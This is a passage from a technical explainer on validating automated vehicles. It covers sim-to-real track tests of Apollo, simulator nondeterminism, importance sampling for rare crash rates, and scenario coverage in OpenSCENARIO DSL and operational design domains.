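| S1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 |

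Five of the eight runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe. If the six unsafe runs had fallen at random among the 23, the chance that five or more would be runs of F1 or F2 would be just under 1%. Repeated runs of the same case aren't fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure implies. Simulation was still useful for choosing what to test, because a random sample of 23 cases from the program would have had only about a 37% chance of including any simulated failure.

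In the run that ended in a collision, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the pedestrian dummy hesitated. Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Fremont and colleagues attribute another unsafe run to Apollo wrongly predicting that the pedestrian would walk around the car. They attribute the other four to planning errors, usually Apollo switching back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first.

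The shares of 5 in 8 and 14 in 15 show how well the simulated results carried over for these seven cases. They aren't estimates of how often the car fails, because the researchers picked the cases by hand, and simulated failures make up 8 of the 23 track runs but only 2% of the program's distribution.

Weighting the two groups by their shares of the distribution doesn't fix this. It gives 2% × 5/8 + 98% × 1/15, or about 7.8%, but 6.5 of those percentage points come from a single unsafe run of M3. The researchers had chosen M3 because it was close to failures, so it doesn't represent the cases that passed. Fifteen runs are also too few. Even if they were independent draws from the passing cases, one failure would be consistent with any rate from about 0.2% to 32%.

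### The gap between simulation and the track

M3 kept a minimum distance of 5.85 metres in simulation, more than S1, but only 1.94 metres in one track run. In the other two track runs, the minimum distances were 5.73 and 6.36 metres, close to the simulated value. M2's minimum distance ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 metres over five runs with the same settings. The difference between a simulation and a single track run therefore combines simulator error with variation between track runs.

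Some of this variation came from the test procedure, since an operator started the dummy by hand and GPS errors could shift the car's starting point. Other differences came from the simulator's lidar (a laser scanner), which could return fewer points than the real one, and from running Apollo on different hardware in the car, which changed its timing.

To remove the timing error from starting the dummy by hand, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with accurate GPS records and worked out when the dummy had started moving. They ran five identical simulations of each run with those timings. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope.

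They compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest mismatch between two paths in position or timing. The distance is 1 if two otherwise identical paths differ by 1 metre at one point or by 1 second throughout. The real paths were on average about 5 to 11 from their simulations, while simulations of the same run were about 1 to 4 from each other.

A proven upper limit on this distance would let testers make guarantees about the real car. If the simulated car kept the rule by a margin larger than the limit, the real car would keep it too. Distances of 5 to 11 would require a very large margin. Even if we treat the 5 as metres and ignore timing, the simulated car would have to stay 7.5 metres from the pedestrian to guarantee 2.5 metres on the track, and none of the seven cases reached 6 metres in simulation. Four runs also can't establish an upper limit. Fremont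 and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support such guarantees.

### Why replay failed with a deterministic simulator

The car took a somewhat different path in each of the five simulations of a track run, even though the settings were the same and LGSVL is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result. Fremont and colleagues inferred that the variation came from Apollo or from the interface that passes messages between Apollo and the simulator without synchronizing the two programs. A seed would have fixed the pedestrian's delay, distance and hesitation, but not the car's response.

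*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on Apollo, points to the timing of messages. It explains that Apollo's planning module, which chooses the car's path, always gives the same output for the same input. But Apollo's modules run at the same time, and the planner uses the latest messages it has received. If a message about a pedestrian arrives slightly late, the planner may use an older one and choose a different path. The new path changes what the car senses next, so a small difference can grow.

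Huai and colleagues simulated 6,158 scenarios from eight test generators, and 658 ended in a collision. They reran those 658 scenarios nine times. Each rerun reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine.

The researchers chose F1 and F2 for the GoMentum track tests because each had failed in one simulation. A case that fails only some of the time may pass on the next run even in the same simulator, so some of the three safe track runs of F1 and F2 may have nothing to do with the gap between simulation and reality. Simulating both cases many times before the track tests would have shown how often each one fails.

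The 2% failure rate is less affected. Each of the 1,294 simulations used one random draw of the pedestrian's settings and one draw of the software's timing, so the share of failures estimates the failure rate over both. A new set of simulations can therefore re-estimate the rate even when individual failures can't be replayed. But the timing is then part of the test distribution even though the scenario program doesn't specify it, so someone who runs the same program on a slower or busier computer may get a different failure rate.

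Huai and colleagues' method, DeFT, can replay part of the system. It records the messages between Apollo's modules during a simulation, reconstructs the planner's input at each moment, and runs the planner alone on those inputs. This reproduced the faulty plan for all 658 collisions in every rerun. An engineer can use such a test to check whether a repair changes the bad decision, but not to measure how often the software would get into that situation. Once the repaired planner picks a different path, the rest of the recording no longer applies.

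### When the simulator itself varies

Other simulators can themselves introduce variation between runs. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, tested CARLA without any self-driving software. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes at a junction, and the researchers ran each of six scenes 1,000 times at several levels of load on the computer. The largest standard deviation in a car's position across the repeats was 59 centimetres. In scenes with only pedestrians, the variation was far smaller than the width of an atom.

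Collisions and heavy computer load caused the largest deviations. In one scene, a car hit a pedestrian, and about five seconds later the path of an uninvolved second car also began to vary. Chance and colleagues could keep the variation below 1 centimetre by using no more than 75% of the computer's capacity and ignoring everything after a collision.

Large deviations can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 repeats were practically identical, and three were off by more than 10 centimetres. If three in a thousand is the true rate, a tester who repeated the scene 100 times would have about a 74% chance of seeing no large deviation.

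Small deviations matter if they change the result of a test. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with a driving system that uses a neural network. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of traffic violations changed between runs. Most of the variation was in collisions with other vehicles and driving too slowly. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, the count changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The two experiments used different driving systems and scenarios, so they don't isolate the simulator's effect.

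In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs already differed within the driving system's first three observations, so the main cause was probably how CARLA sets up a scene. This might be fixable. In the meantime, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment to see how much the results vary.

When tests are repeated, the number of failures also depends on how the results are combined. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied five combinations of simulator and driving system, in which between 1% and 74% of tests sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Running each test several times and keeping the worst result revealed between 12 and 888 more failures than running each test once.

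Running each instance several times is useful for finding faults, but it changes what the failure count measures. An instance that fails in 20% of runs has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten. A tester who counts an instance as a failure whenever any run fails will report a much higher failure rate than one who runs each instance once, even though the car and the program are the same. To estimate how often the car fails, the tester should run each instance once or average over its runs.

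The same test can also pass in one simulator and fail in another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search that runs each test in several simulators to find failures they have in common. In earlier work, two simulators combined predicted failures in a more faithful digital model better than either did alone. A shared failure is less likely to be a quirk of one simulator. But a failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real, so the share of tests that fail in all of them could be lower than the real failure rate.

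Robots can have the same problem. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a small wheeled robot for which the same test can pass in one run and fail in the next because of differences in physics calculations, image processing and communication delays.

### Searching real recordings for a scenario

Track tests are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to check simulated failures against existing recordings. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) use a Scenic program as a search query. If a car detector fails on a certain kind of simulated scene, they search a collection of real images for similar scenes and test the detector on those.

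An image matches if the scene in it lies in the program's support. The algorithm uses a map of the roads and labels that give each object's position, direction and type, not the image itself. It converts the program into mathematical constraints. A solver then checks one property at a time, such as the first car's position and then its direction, to determine whether any allowed values fit. The image may contain extra objects, so a program for two cars can match a street with three.

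Kim and colleagues tested the method on 700 images of Boston from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and compared it with three people who searched by hand. An image counted as a human match only if all three people chose it.

| Scenario | Human matches | Algorithm's matches |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing the car's path | 5 | 7 |
| Car driving against traffic | 0 | 2 |
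| Two vehicles in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| Another car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had agreed on. Of its 16 extra pedestrian images, eight were matches that the people had missed and eight were wrong. The wrong ones had errors in their labels, such as placing a pedestrian inside the intersection who was actually standing on the sidewalk.

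This version handles only still scenes. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* extends the method to movement. A recording matches a program if the program could generate its opening scene and each object then behaves in a way the program allows, given what has happened so far. For example, if a program has a car change lanes at a random distance of 1 to 15 metres from an obstacle, a recorded lane change at any distance in that range matches. The new algorithm was more accurate than commercial models that interpret video, and orders of magnitude faster.

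The GoMentum program places the car and the pedestrian at exact coordinates at one intersection, so it cannot generate a scene recorded on any other street. To use it this way, someone would have to replace the coordinates with a general description, such as any right turn with a pedestrian ahead.

Recordings are also better for testing detection than planning. A detector can run on recorded sensor data just as it would in traffic, so a tester can see whether it misses a pedestrian. A planner can also run on a recording, but the recorded car and pedestrian won't react to its decisions, so a tester can't see how Apollo's switching between yielding and going first would have ended.

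A match still doesn't test the program's probabilities, and Kim and colleagues leave queries that account for those probabilities to future work. The number of matches also depends on how the recordings were chosen. By the rule of three, finding no cut-in among 700 randomly chosen images would suggest that fewer than about 0.4% of such images contain one. But the researchers had first removed every image with more than four objects to make the search manageable for people, so the 0.4% limit would not apply to busy streets.

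## Estimating rare crashes by sampling dangerous traffic more often

At GoMentum, a pedestrian hesitated in front of the car in every test, so 1,294 simulations were enough to measure a failure rate of 2%. Serious crashes are far rarer in ordinary traffic. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The benchmarks were the 2013 rates for US drivers, 1.09 deaths and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

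| What the test miles should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion.

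*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its accident-free miles. Engineers take extensive precautions before putting a car on the road, so the post's author and colleagues prefer to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. This can reduce the miles needed, but only if the earlier evidence is sound.

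Simulated miles are cheaper than road miles and endanger nobody, but the same sample-size requirement applies. If the failure rate per run is r, estimating it with a standard error of r/10 takes about 100/r independent runs. The rarer the failure, the more of those runs contain nothing of interest.

### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often than they occur, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of instance x in the deployment distribution, or in the tester's best model of it. Let f(x) be 1 if the car fails on x and 0 if it passes. The failure rate is the sum over all instances

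r = Σ p(x) f(x).

The tester draws from another distribution, q, in which dangerous instances are common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

r = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) over instances drawn from q, so she can estimate it from n of them:

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The factor w(x) is the weight. If she draws a situation 5,000 times as often as it occurs in traffic, each failure in it counts for 1/5,000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals r, provided that q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is above zero and the car can fail. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out the failures that q never produces.

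An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one experiment. Its variance is

(1/n) × (Σ p(x) w(x) f(x) − r²).

Only failures contribute to the sum, each by its probability times its weight. The variance is small if q draws every kind of failure often, and very large if q hardly ever draws a failure that is fairly common under p. The ideal q would draw only failures, in proportion to p(x). Every weight would then equal r, and a single run would give the exact answer, but the tester would need to know r already to construct this q.

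### A hazard that occurs once in 10,000 runs

Suppose a hazard, such as a truck shedding its load, occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs, and the car fails in half of those. If the car never fails otherwise, its failure rate is 0.00005. Estimating that rate by plain sampling, with a standard error of 10% of the rate, takes about 2,000,000 runs.

The tester instead draws the hazard in half of her runs. Each hazard run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and each ordinary run has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or almost 2. In 300 runs she expects 150 hazards and 75 failures, which gives an estimate of 75 × 0.0002/300 = 0.00005. The sum in the variance formula is 0.00005 × 0.0002 = 10⁻⁸, or 4r². Subtracting r² and dividing by 300 gives a variance of 3r²/300 = 0.01r². The standard error is therefore 10% of the rate, with 300 runs instead of 2,000,000.

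Now suppose the car also has an unsuspected fault that makes it fail in 1 of 10,000 ordinary runs. Ordinary runs make up nearly all of traffic, so the fault raises the overall failure rate from 0.00005 to about 0.00015. But the tester's sample contains only about 150 ordinary runs, so the chance that the fault causes a failure in any of them is about 1.5%.

In the other 98.5% of cases, she reports a failure rate of about 0.00005 with a standard error of 10%, though the true rate is three times as high. If the fault appears once, its weight of almost 2 raises the estimate to about 0.0067, roughly 45 times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over all possible samples, but almost none of them is close to it.

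With the fault included, it takes about 890,000 runs to reach a true standard error of 10%, while plain sampling would need only 670,000. The tester can't see this in her results because she calculates the standard error from the failures she has found.

She has some protection because half of her runs are ordinary, so no weight exceeds 2 and the variance can't be much more than twice that of plain sampling. If she had drawn ordinary traffic in only 1 of 1,000 runs, a run with the hidden fault would have had a weight of about 1,000. She can also report the ordinary runs separately. By the rule of three, she can conclude from 150 ordinary runs without a failure only that the car fails in less than about 2% of them, which is 400 times her estimate of the overall rate. She would need about 30,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing the hidden fault at least once.

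### The cross-entropy method on a simulated highway

The tester in the example knew which hazard to sample more often, but O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used an algorithm to find the dangerous conditions in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They simulated a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with one car under test and five others.

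To model how people drive, O'Kelly and colleagues used NGSim, a public collection of highway traffic recordings. They used generative adversarial imitation learning to train neural networks to imitate the recorded drivers. In this method, one network drives and a second learns to distinguish its driving from the recordings. The first is rewarded when the second classifies its driving as human. They trained several driving networks this way and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the network's last layer. Each simulation draws a new set of weights from this distribution, so the surrounding cars drive slightly differently each time.

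Only part of the distribution came from the recordings. The researchers assumed the starting conditions, such as initial speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second, with speeds near the middle of that range most likely.

They measured danger by time to collision, which is how long two cars would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. A run counted as dangerous if its shortest time to collision fell below a threshold, such as 0.14 seconds. The estimated rates therefore include both crashes and very close calls.

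Almost no run in normal traffic is that dangerous, so at first there is hardly anything to learn from. The cross-entropy method gets around this by learning from the most dangerous runs it has:

1. Draw 5,000 scenarios from the current sampling distribution and simulate them.
2. Keep the most dangerous 1%, even if none of them is below the threshold yet.
3. Weight each of these by p(x)/q(x), so that scenarios that are likelier in normal traffic count for more.
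4. Move the sampling distribution's settings toward the weighted average of the kept scenarios. Blend in the old settings so that they don't jump.
5. Repeat for 100 rounds. As the sampled traffic becomes more dangerous, so does its most dangerous 1%.
6. Pick the round whose most dangerous 1% was the worst, fix its sampling distribution, draw new scenarios from it and compute the weighted estimate.

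The method is named after the measure of difference between distributions that it minimizes. It searches a chosen family of distributions for the one closest to the ideal q. In simulated highway traffic drawn from the learned distribution, other cars boxed in the car under test, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster.

O'Kelly and colleagues report that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. For a driving system that relied mainly on lidar, they also ran 1.3 million plain simulations as a reference. The table gives dangerous events per million runs, plus or minus one standard error.

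| Time to collision below | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At 0.14 seconds, plain sampling would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match the precision of the cross-entropy estimate. At 0.20 seconds, where dangerous events are more common, the cross-entropy method had no advantage.

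These figures leave out the 500,000 simulations used for learning (100 rounds of 5,000), which came on top of the 100,000 for the estimate. With 600,000 runs, plain sampling would have had a standard error of about 4.6 per million at 0.14 seconds, roughly half that of the cross-entropy estimate. For a camera-based system, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower, the researchers used only 20 rounds of 1,000 for learning. There, the cross-entropy method needed fewer runs overall than plain sampling at the rarer thresholds.

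In seven of the eight comparisons across the two systems, the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the best plain estimate. At the 0.19-second threshold for the lidar system, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. The thresholds overlap, so the eight results aren't independent, and chance could explain them. But a sampling distribution that neglects some dangerous scenarios would also produce estimates that are usually too low, as in the example with the hidden fault.

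*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows the problem in a mathematical test case with three separate failure regions. When the method used a narrow family of distributions, it missed the third region while learning, and its estimates were clearly biased compared with a reference from 100 million plain samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

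### Training the surrounding traffic

Longer drives make the weights harder to control. The other cars make random choices at every time step, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q for those choices. If changing the traffic raises the average squared weight by 1% per step, that average grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps (100 seconds at ten steps per second), and a few runs with very large weights dominate the estimate.

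*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) keeps the weights under control by changing the traffic only rarely. At each step, every surrounding car has 33 options: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. The cars normally choose among these with probabilities from a model fitted to recorded driving. When a crash becomes possible within about a second, the method picks the most critical car and raises the probability of its most dangerous maneuver. All the other cars keep their normal probabilities. At most steps no probabilities change, so the ratio is 1 and the weight stays the same.

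A neural network sets the raised probability, anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9%. Feng and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward derived from the variance formula. The reward is zero for a simulation without a crash, while a crash incurs a penalty that grows with its weight. The network therefore learns to draw likely crashes more often, which reduces their weights.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because almost every step of almost every simulation has nothing to do with a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the non-critical steps and joined the critical ones together, a method they call dense learning. In a simpler task, training traffic just to cause crashes, the method removed 99.3% of the steps. The network learned from the remaining 0.7% but made no progress when trained on all the steps.

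If the network learns from traffic that it controls, it can reduce its penalties by no longer producing crashes with large weights. Feng and colleagues found that such a network stopped producing crashes that were hard to evaluate, and that the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They instead collected all the training data with a fixed rule that chose the dangerous maneuver 1% of the time at critical moments.

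They measured the gain by the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%. Plain sampling needs about 30 crashes to reach that precision.

| Test | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
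| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

On the test tracks, a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove among virtual cars. The speed-ups there are much larger, partly because the virtual cars used simpler driving models. Feng and colleagues explain that they replaced the fitted traffic because it would still have required around 10,000 loops of the track, too many for a university group. The 156 and 117 tests measure crash rates in the simplified traffic.

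The speed-ups exclude the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. But the trained traffic can be reused. When Feng and colleagues tested a second driving model in it without retraining, the speed-up was again about a thousandfold.

To check for bias, they compared the weighted results on the 400-metre highway with 234 million plain simulations. The two crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests. But at a rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs, the plain simulations contained only about 37 crashes. The rates could therefore agree even if the trained traffic never produced a kind of crash that made up one twentieth of the total.

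### Fitting the traffic to driving data

More tests can't correct a wrong p(x), just as they couldn't correct the usage log behind the deletion program. If the hazard probability in the worked example came from four cases in 40,000 recorded drives, a 95% confidence interval for the car's failure rate would run from about 0.000014 to 0.00013, even though the standard error calculated from the 300 simulations is only 10%.

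O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their failure rate is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution of road conditions and human driving can be estimated. They add that the method can still find dangerous scenarios efficiently even if the distribution is wrong. Recordings of people driving among other human drivers also can't show how people respond to a self-driving car.

Feng and colleagues fitted their traffic to two large collections of driving data from Michigan and argued that results in it can represent real-world safety. Several of the same researchers were more cautious in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They note that traffic fitted to recordings can drive realistically and still crash at the wrong rate, because the recordings contain so few crashes.

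The researchers fix this by adding human error. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. The researchers multiply the probability of each kind of error by a factor between 0.5 and 2, rerun the traffic and repeat until the mix of crashes resembles official records. In each round, they assume that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to its probability, which is only roughly true for small changes.

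Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, compared their simulated traffic, which had 2.93 crashes per million miles, with Michigan crash records, which give 3.00. Since the calibration adjusts the traffic toward recorded crashes, the close match mostly confirms that the calibration worked. A stronger test would compare something the researchers hadn't fitted, such as the frequency of near misses. They had no real data to check the simulation's traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

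In this traffic, a recent version of Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Even a tenfold error in the traffic model would not change the conclusion that the software drives much worse than people. For a car about as safe as a human driver, a twofold error could determine whether it passes.

The gain from importance sampling also depends on how safe the car is. Plain sampling would reach a standard error of 10% after about 33,000 simulated miles at Autoware's crash rate, but would need about 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver.

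Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving, in place of the car under test, to decide which maneuvers are dangerous. The method therefore samples more of the situations in which a human might crash. If the car under test brakes hard for a shadow on an empty road, nothing in the surrounding traffic looks dangerous, so the method produces that situation no more often than plain sampling would. This is the hidden fault from the earlier example, and running far fewer tests makes it easier to miss.

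Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather, so their crash rates don't account for icy roads. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations of dangerous traffic are biased in how people behave, how vehicles move and how often different scenes occur. It uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated cars.

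*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) avoids the need for large driving datasets by leaving out how likely each scenario is. It measures the volume of the scenario space that is dangerous for a car, and notes that weighting this volume by the probability of each scenario gives a crash rate. Without the weights, a cut-in at a distance drivers almost never choose counts as much as one that happens every day.

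Testers who save p(x), q(x) and the result of every run can update the failure rate later without running the simulations again. When better traffic data arrive, they replace p(x) and recalculate the weights. Another team can do the same with data for its own city. The new estimate becomes unreliable if the new traffic often contains situations that were rarely sampled from q, because the few runs that cover them then get very large weights.

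### Searches that find crashes but give no rate

Many testing tools, like VerifAI's falsification, use earlier results to steer toward failures, so the share of tests that fail is not the failure rate in ordinary driving. If a search finds 50 crashes in 1,000 simulations, they could all come from a situation that occurs once in a hundred drives or once in a billion. Correcting for this with importance sampling would require the probability that the search would choose each test, which many searches don't define.

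O'Kelly and colleagues criticize this kind of testing because it doesn't show how likely each crash is, which engineers need to know to decide what to repair first. A traffic model partly solves this by letting engineers rank the crashes by p(x). If the scenarios are discrete, adding up the probabilities of the different crashes found gives a lower limit on the failure rate, but no upper limit, because the search may have missed other crashes. With continuous quantities such as speed and distance, each exact scenario has probability zero, so even the lower limit requires knowing how far the conditions can change before the crash no longer happens.

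Searches are still valuable for finding faults. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two methods, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling, to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both found failures where plain sampling found none. The paper then used a statistical technique to reduce the failures to a few typical patterns and identify the moments that most influenced the outcome. Finding one failure proves that the failure rate is above zero, and the plain sampling runs, which had no failures, put an upper limit on it, but the true rate could be anywhere in between.

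Liu and colleagues tested Autoware on 14 driving skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, separately from estimating a crash rate. For the skill tests, they deliberately chose more of the riskier cases. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. Of the tests with pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, 79% ended in a collision. That shows a serious weakness, but it doesn't mean that Autoware would hit 79% of such pedestrians in traffic, where most leave more room.

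A tester can use the results of a search to design q and then estimate the crash rate. She makes the conditions around the known crashes more common, reserves a fixed share of the runs for ordinary traffic, and then stops adjusting q. She draws new instances from q, weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), and reports how many of the runs were ordinary. The crashes from the search don't count toward the estimate.

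## What it means to have covered a space of driving scenarios

A crash rate is an average over a whole distribution of traffic, so engineers and regulators also want to know which situations the tests included. Suppose a manufacturer reports that its tests covered 95% of cut-ins, in which another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead of the car. This could mean 95% of the speed ranges on a checklist, 95% of the combinations of speed, distance and weather, or 95% of the cut-ins that the car will meet on the road. The same tests can score 100% by one of these counts and less than 1% by another.

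Engineers can write such a checklist in OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language for driving scenarios published by ASAM, a standards body for the car industry. It grew out of M-SDL, which belonged to Foretellix, an Israeli company that sells testing tools. Foretellix still helps write the standard, along with BMW, Bosch and Volvo. ASAM (2026) released the current version, 2.2.0, on March 19, 2026.

### Writing an abstract scenario

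The program below describes a vehicle that cuts in from the left. It adapts examples from *Scenario abstraction* and *Coverage*, two chapters of ASAM's manual for the language.

```
 1  scenario sut.close_cut_in:
 2      street: road with:
 3          keep(it.min_lanes >= 2)
 4      other: vehicle
 5      do cut: cut_in() with:
 6          keep(side == left)
 7          keep(road == street)
 8          keep(car1 == other)
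 9
10  extend sut.close_cut_in:
11      var gap: length = sample(ego.space_gap(other), @cut.end)
12      cover(gap, unit: m, range: [0..60], every: 10, target: 5)
13      cover(kind, expression: other.vehicle_category, target: 5)
14      cover(kind_and_gap, items: [kind, gap], target: 5)
```

Each `keep` states a condition that every instance must meet. Lines 2 and 3 accept any road with at least two lanes, on any map, and line 4 accepts any vehicle. Lines 5 to 8 make that vehicle cut in from the left, using a `cut_in` maneuver that someone has to define in a library first. No line sets a speed, a distance or a place, so a testing tool has to find values that satisfy all the conditions.

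ASAM calls this an abstract scenario. A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, such as a starting speed of 0 to 20 kilometres per hour, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. One scenario is more abstract than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. For example, a cut-in by an emergency vehicle is more abstract than a cut-in by a police car.

The ranges set for a scenario's parameters can allow impossible combinations of values. A car that accelerates steadily from 0 to 40 kilometres per hour in 24 seconds travels 133 metres, so it can't travel 325 metres in that time, even if 24 seconds and 325 metres each lie within their ranges. A coverage score that counts such combinations can never reach 100%.

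OpenSCENARIO DSL has no built-in normal or uniform distribution for choosing values within a range, but ASAM's *Parameter distributions* shows how to get one from external code. OpenSCENARIO XML, an older format that ASAM develops alongside the DSL, supports random distributions, as ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file* explains. A DSL file becomes a scenario program only when the author or the testing tool adds the probabilities.

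### Declaring and counting coverage

Lines 10 to 14 of the program declare what to count. Line 11 measures the gap between the two vehicles at the end of the cut-in. Line 12 divides gaps of 0 to 60 metres into six buckets of 10 metres and sets a target of five runs in each. Line 13 counts the runs for each category of vehicle.

Line 14 counts every combination of category and gap, which ASAM calls cross coverage. If the simulator offers cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles, there are 24 combinations, and testing each one five times takes at least 120 runs.

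The usual score is the number of buckets reached divided by the total, so reaching three of five buckets gives 60%. But in version 2.1.0 of the manual, ASAM notes that the specification doesn't cover how to calculate the score. Two tools could therefore give different scores to a bucket that has had three of its five required runs.

The score also depends on the size of the buckets. Suppose the tests reach every 10-metre bucket except 10 to 20 and 40 to 50 metres, and score 67%. With 20-metre buckets, the same tests would score 100%. The language has an `override` command that lets a project change the buckets, or ignore some values, without editing the original file. Another team therefore needs the final bucket definitions as well as the tests to reproduce a coverage score.

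A bucket counts as reached whether the car drives safely or crashes, so a car could fail every test in a suite with 100% coverage. A separate `record` command captures results such as the time to collision.

### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that an automated driving system is meant to handle. For a city shuttle, this could be one district, in daylight, without snow and below 50 kilometres per hour. The ODD limits the space that the tests have to cover, so the manufacturer doesn't have to test this shuttle on a motorway. The support of the shuttle's scenario program should include all of the conditions in the ODD.

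A narrower ODD is easier to cover. If a manufacturer has tested its car in every kind of weather except heavy rain, it can raise its coverage to 100% by removing heavy rain from the ODD. This is reasonable only if the car actually stays off the road in heavy rain, and the manufacturer still needs to test what the car does when heavy rain starts during a trip.

An ODD can also differ from the conditions the car actually encounters, which ISO 34503 calls the target operational domain. This difference can matter more than the coverage score. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) identifies measuring this difference as a task for future research.

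They also measured how well recorded traffic covers a list of conditions. They used HighD, a set of drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways, and sorted the traffic into 10 scenario categories, such as cut-ins. They then counted how often each of 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left", occurred in each category. All 180 combinations of tag and category occurred at least 10 times, so coverage was 100% by that standard.

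If the standard is 100 occurrences of each combination, with partial credit for fewer, the counts give an average score of about 97%. But three combinations, all involving lane changes, occurred 15 times or fewer. None of the 18 tags describes weather or lighting, so even the 100% figure doesn't measure coverage of rain or darkness.

### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO publishes several standards for scenario-based testing. ISO 34503 provides a vocabulary for describing an operational design domain (ODD), and ISO 34504 provides matching tags for scenarios. ISO 34502 gives guidance on evaluating safety with scenarios during development. It applies to limited-access highways, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*.

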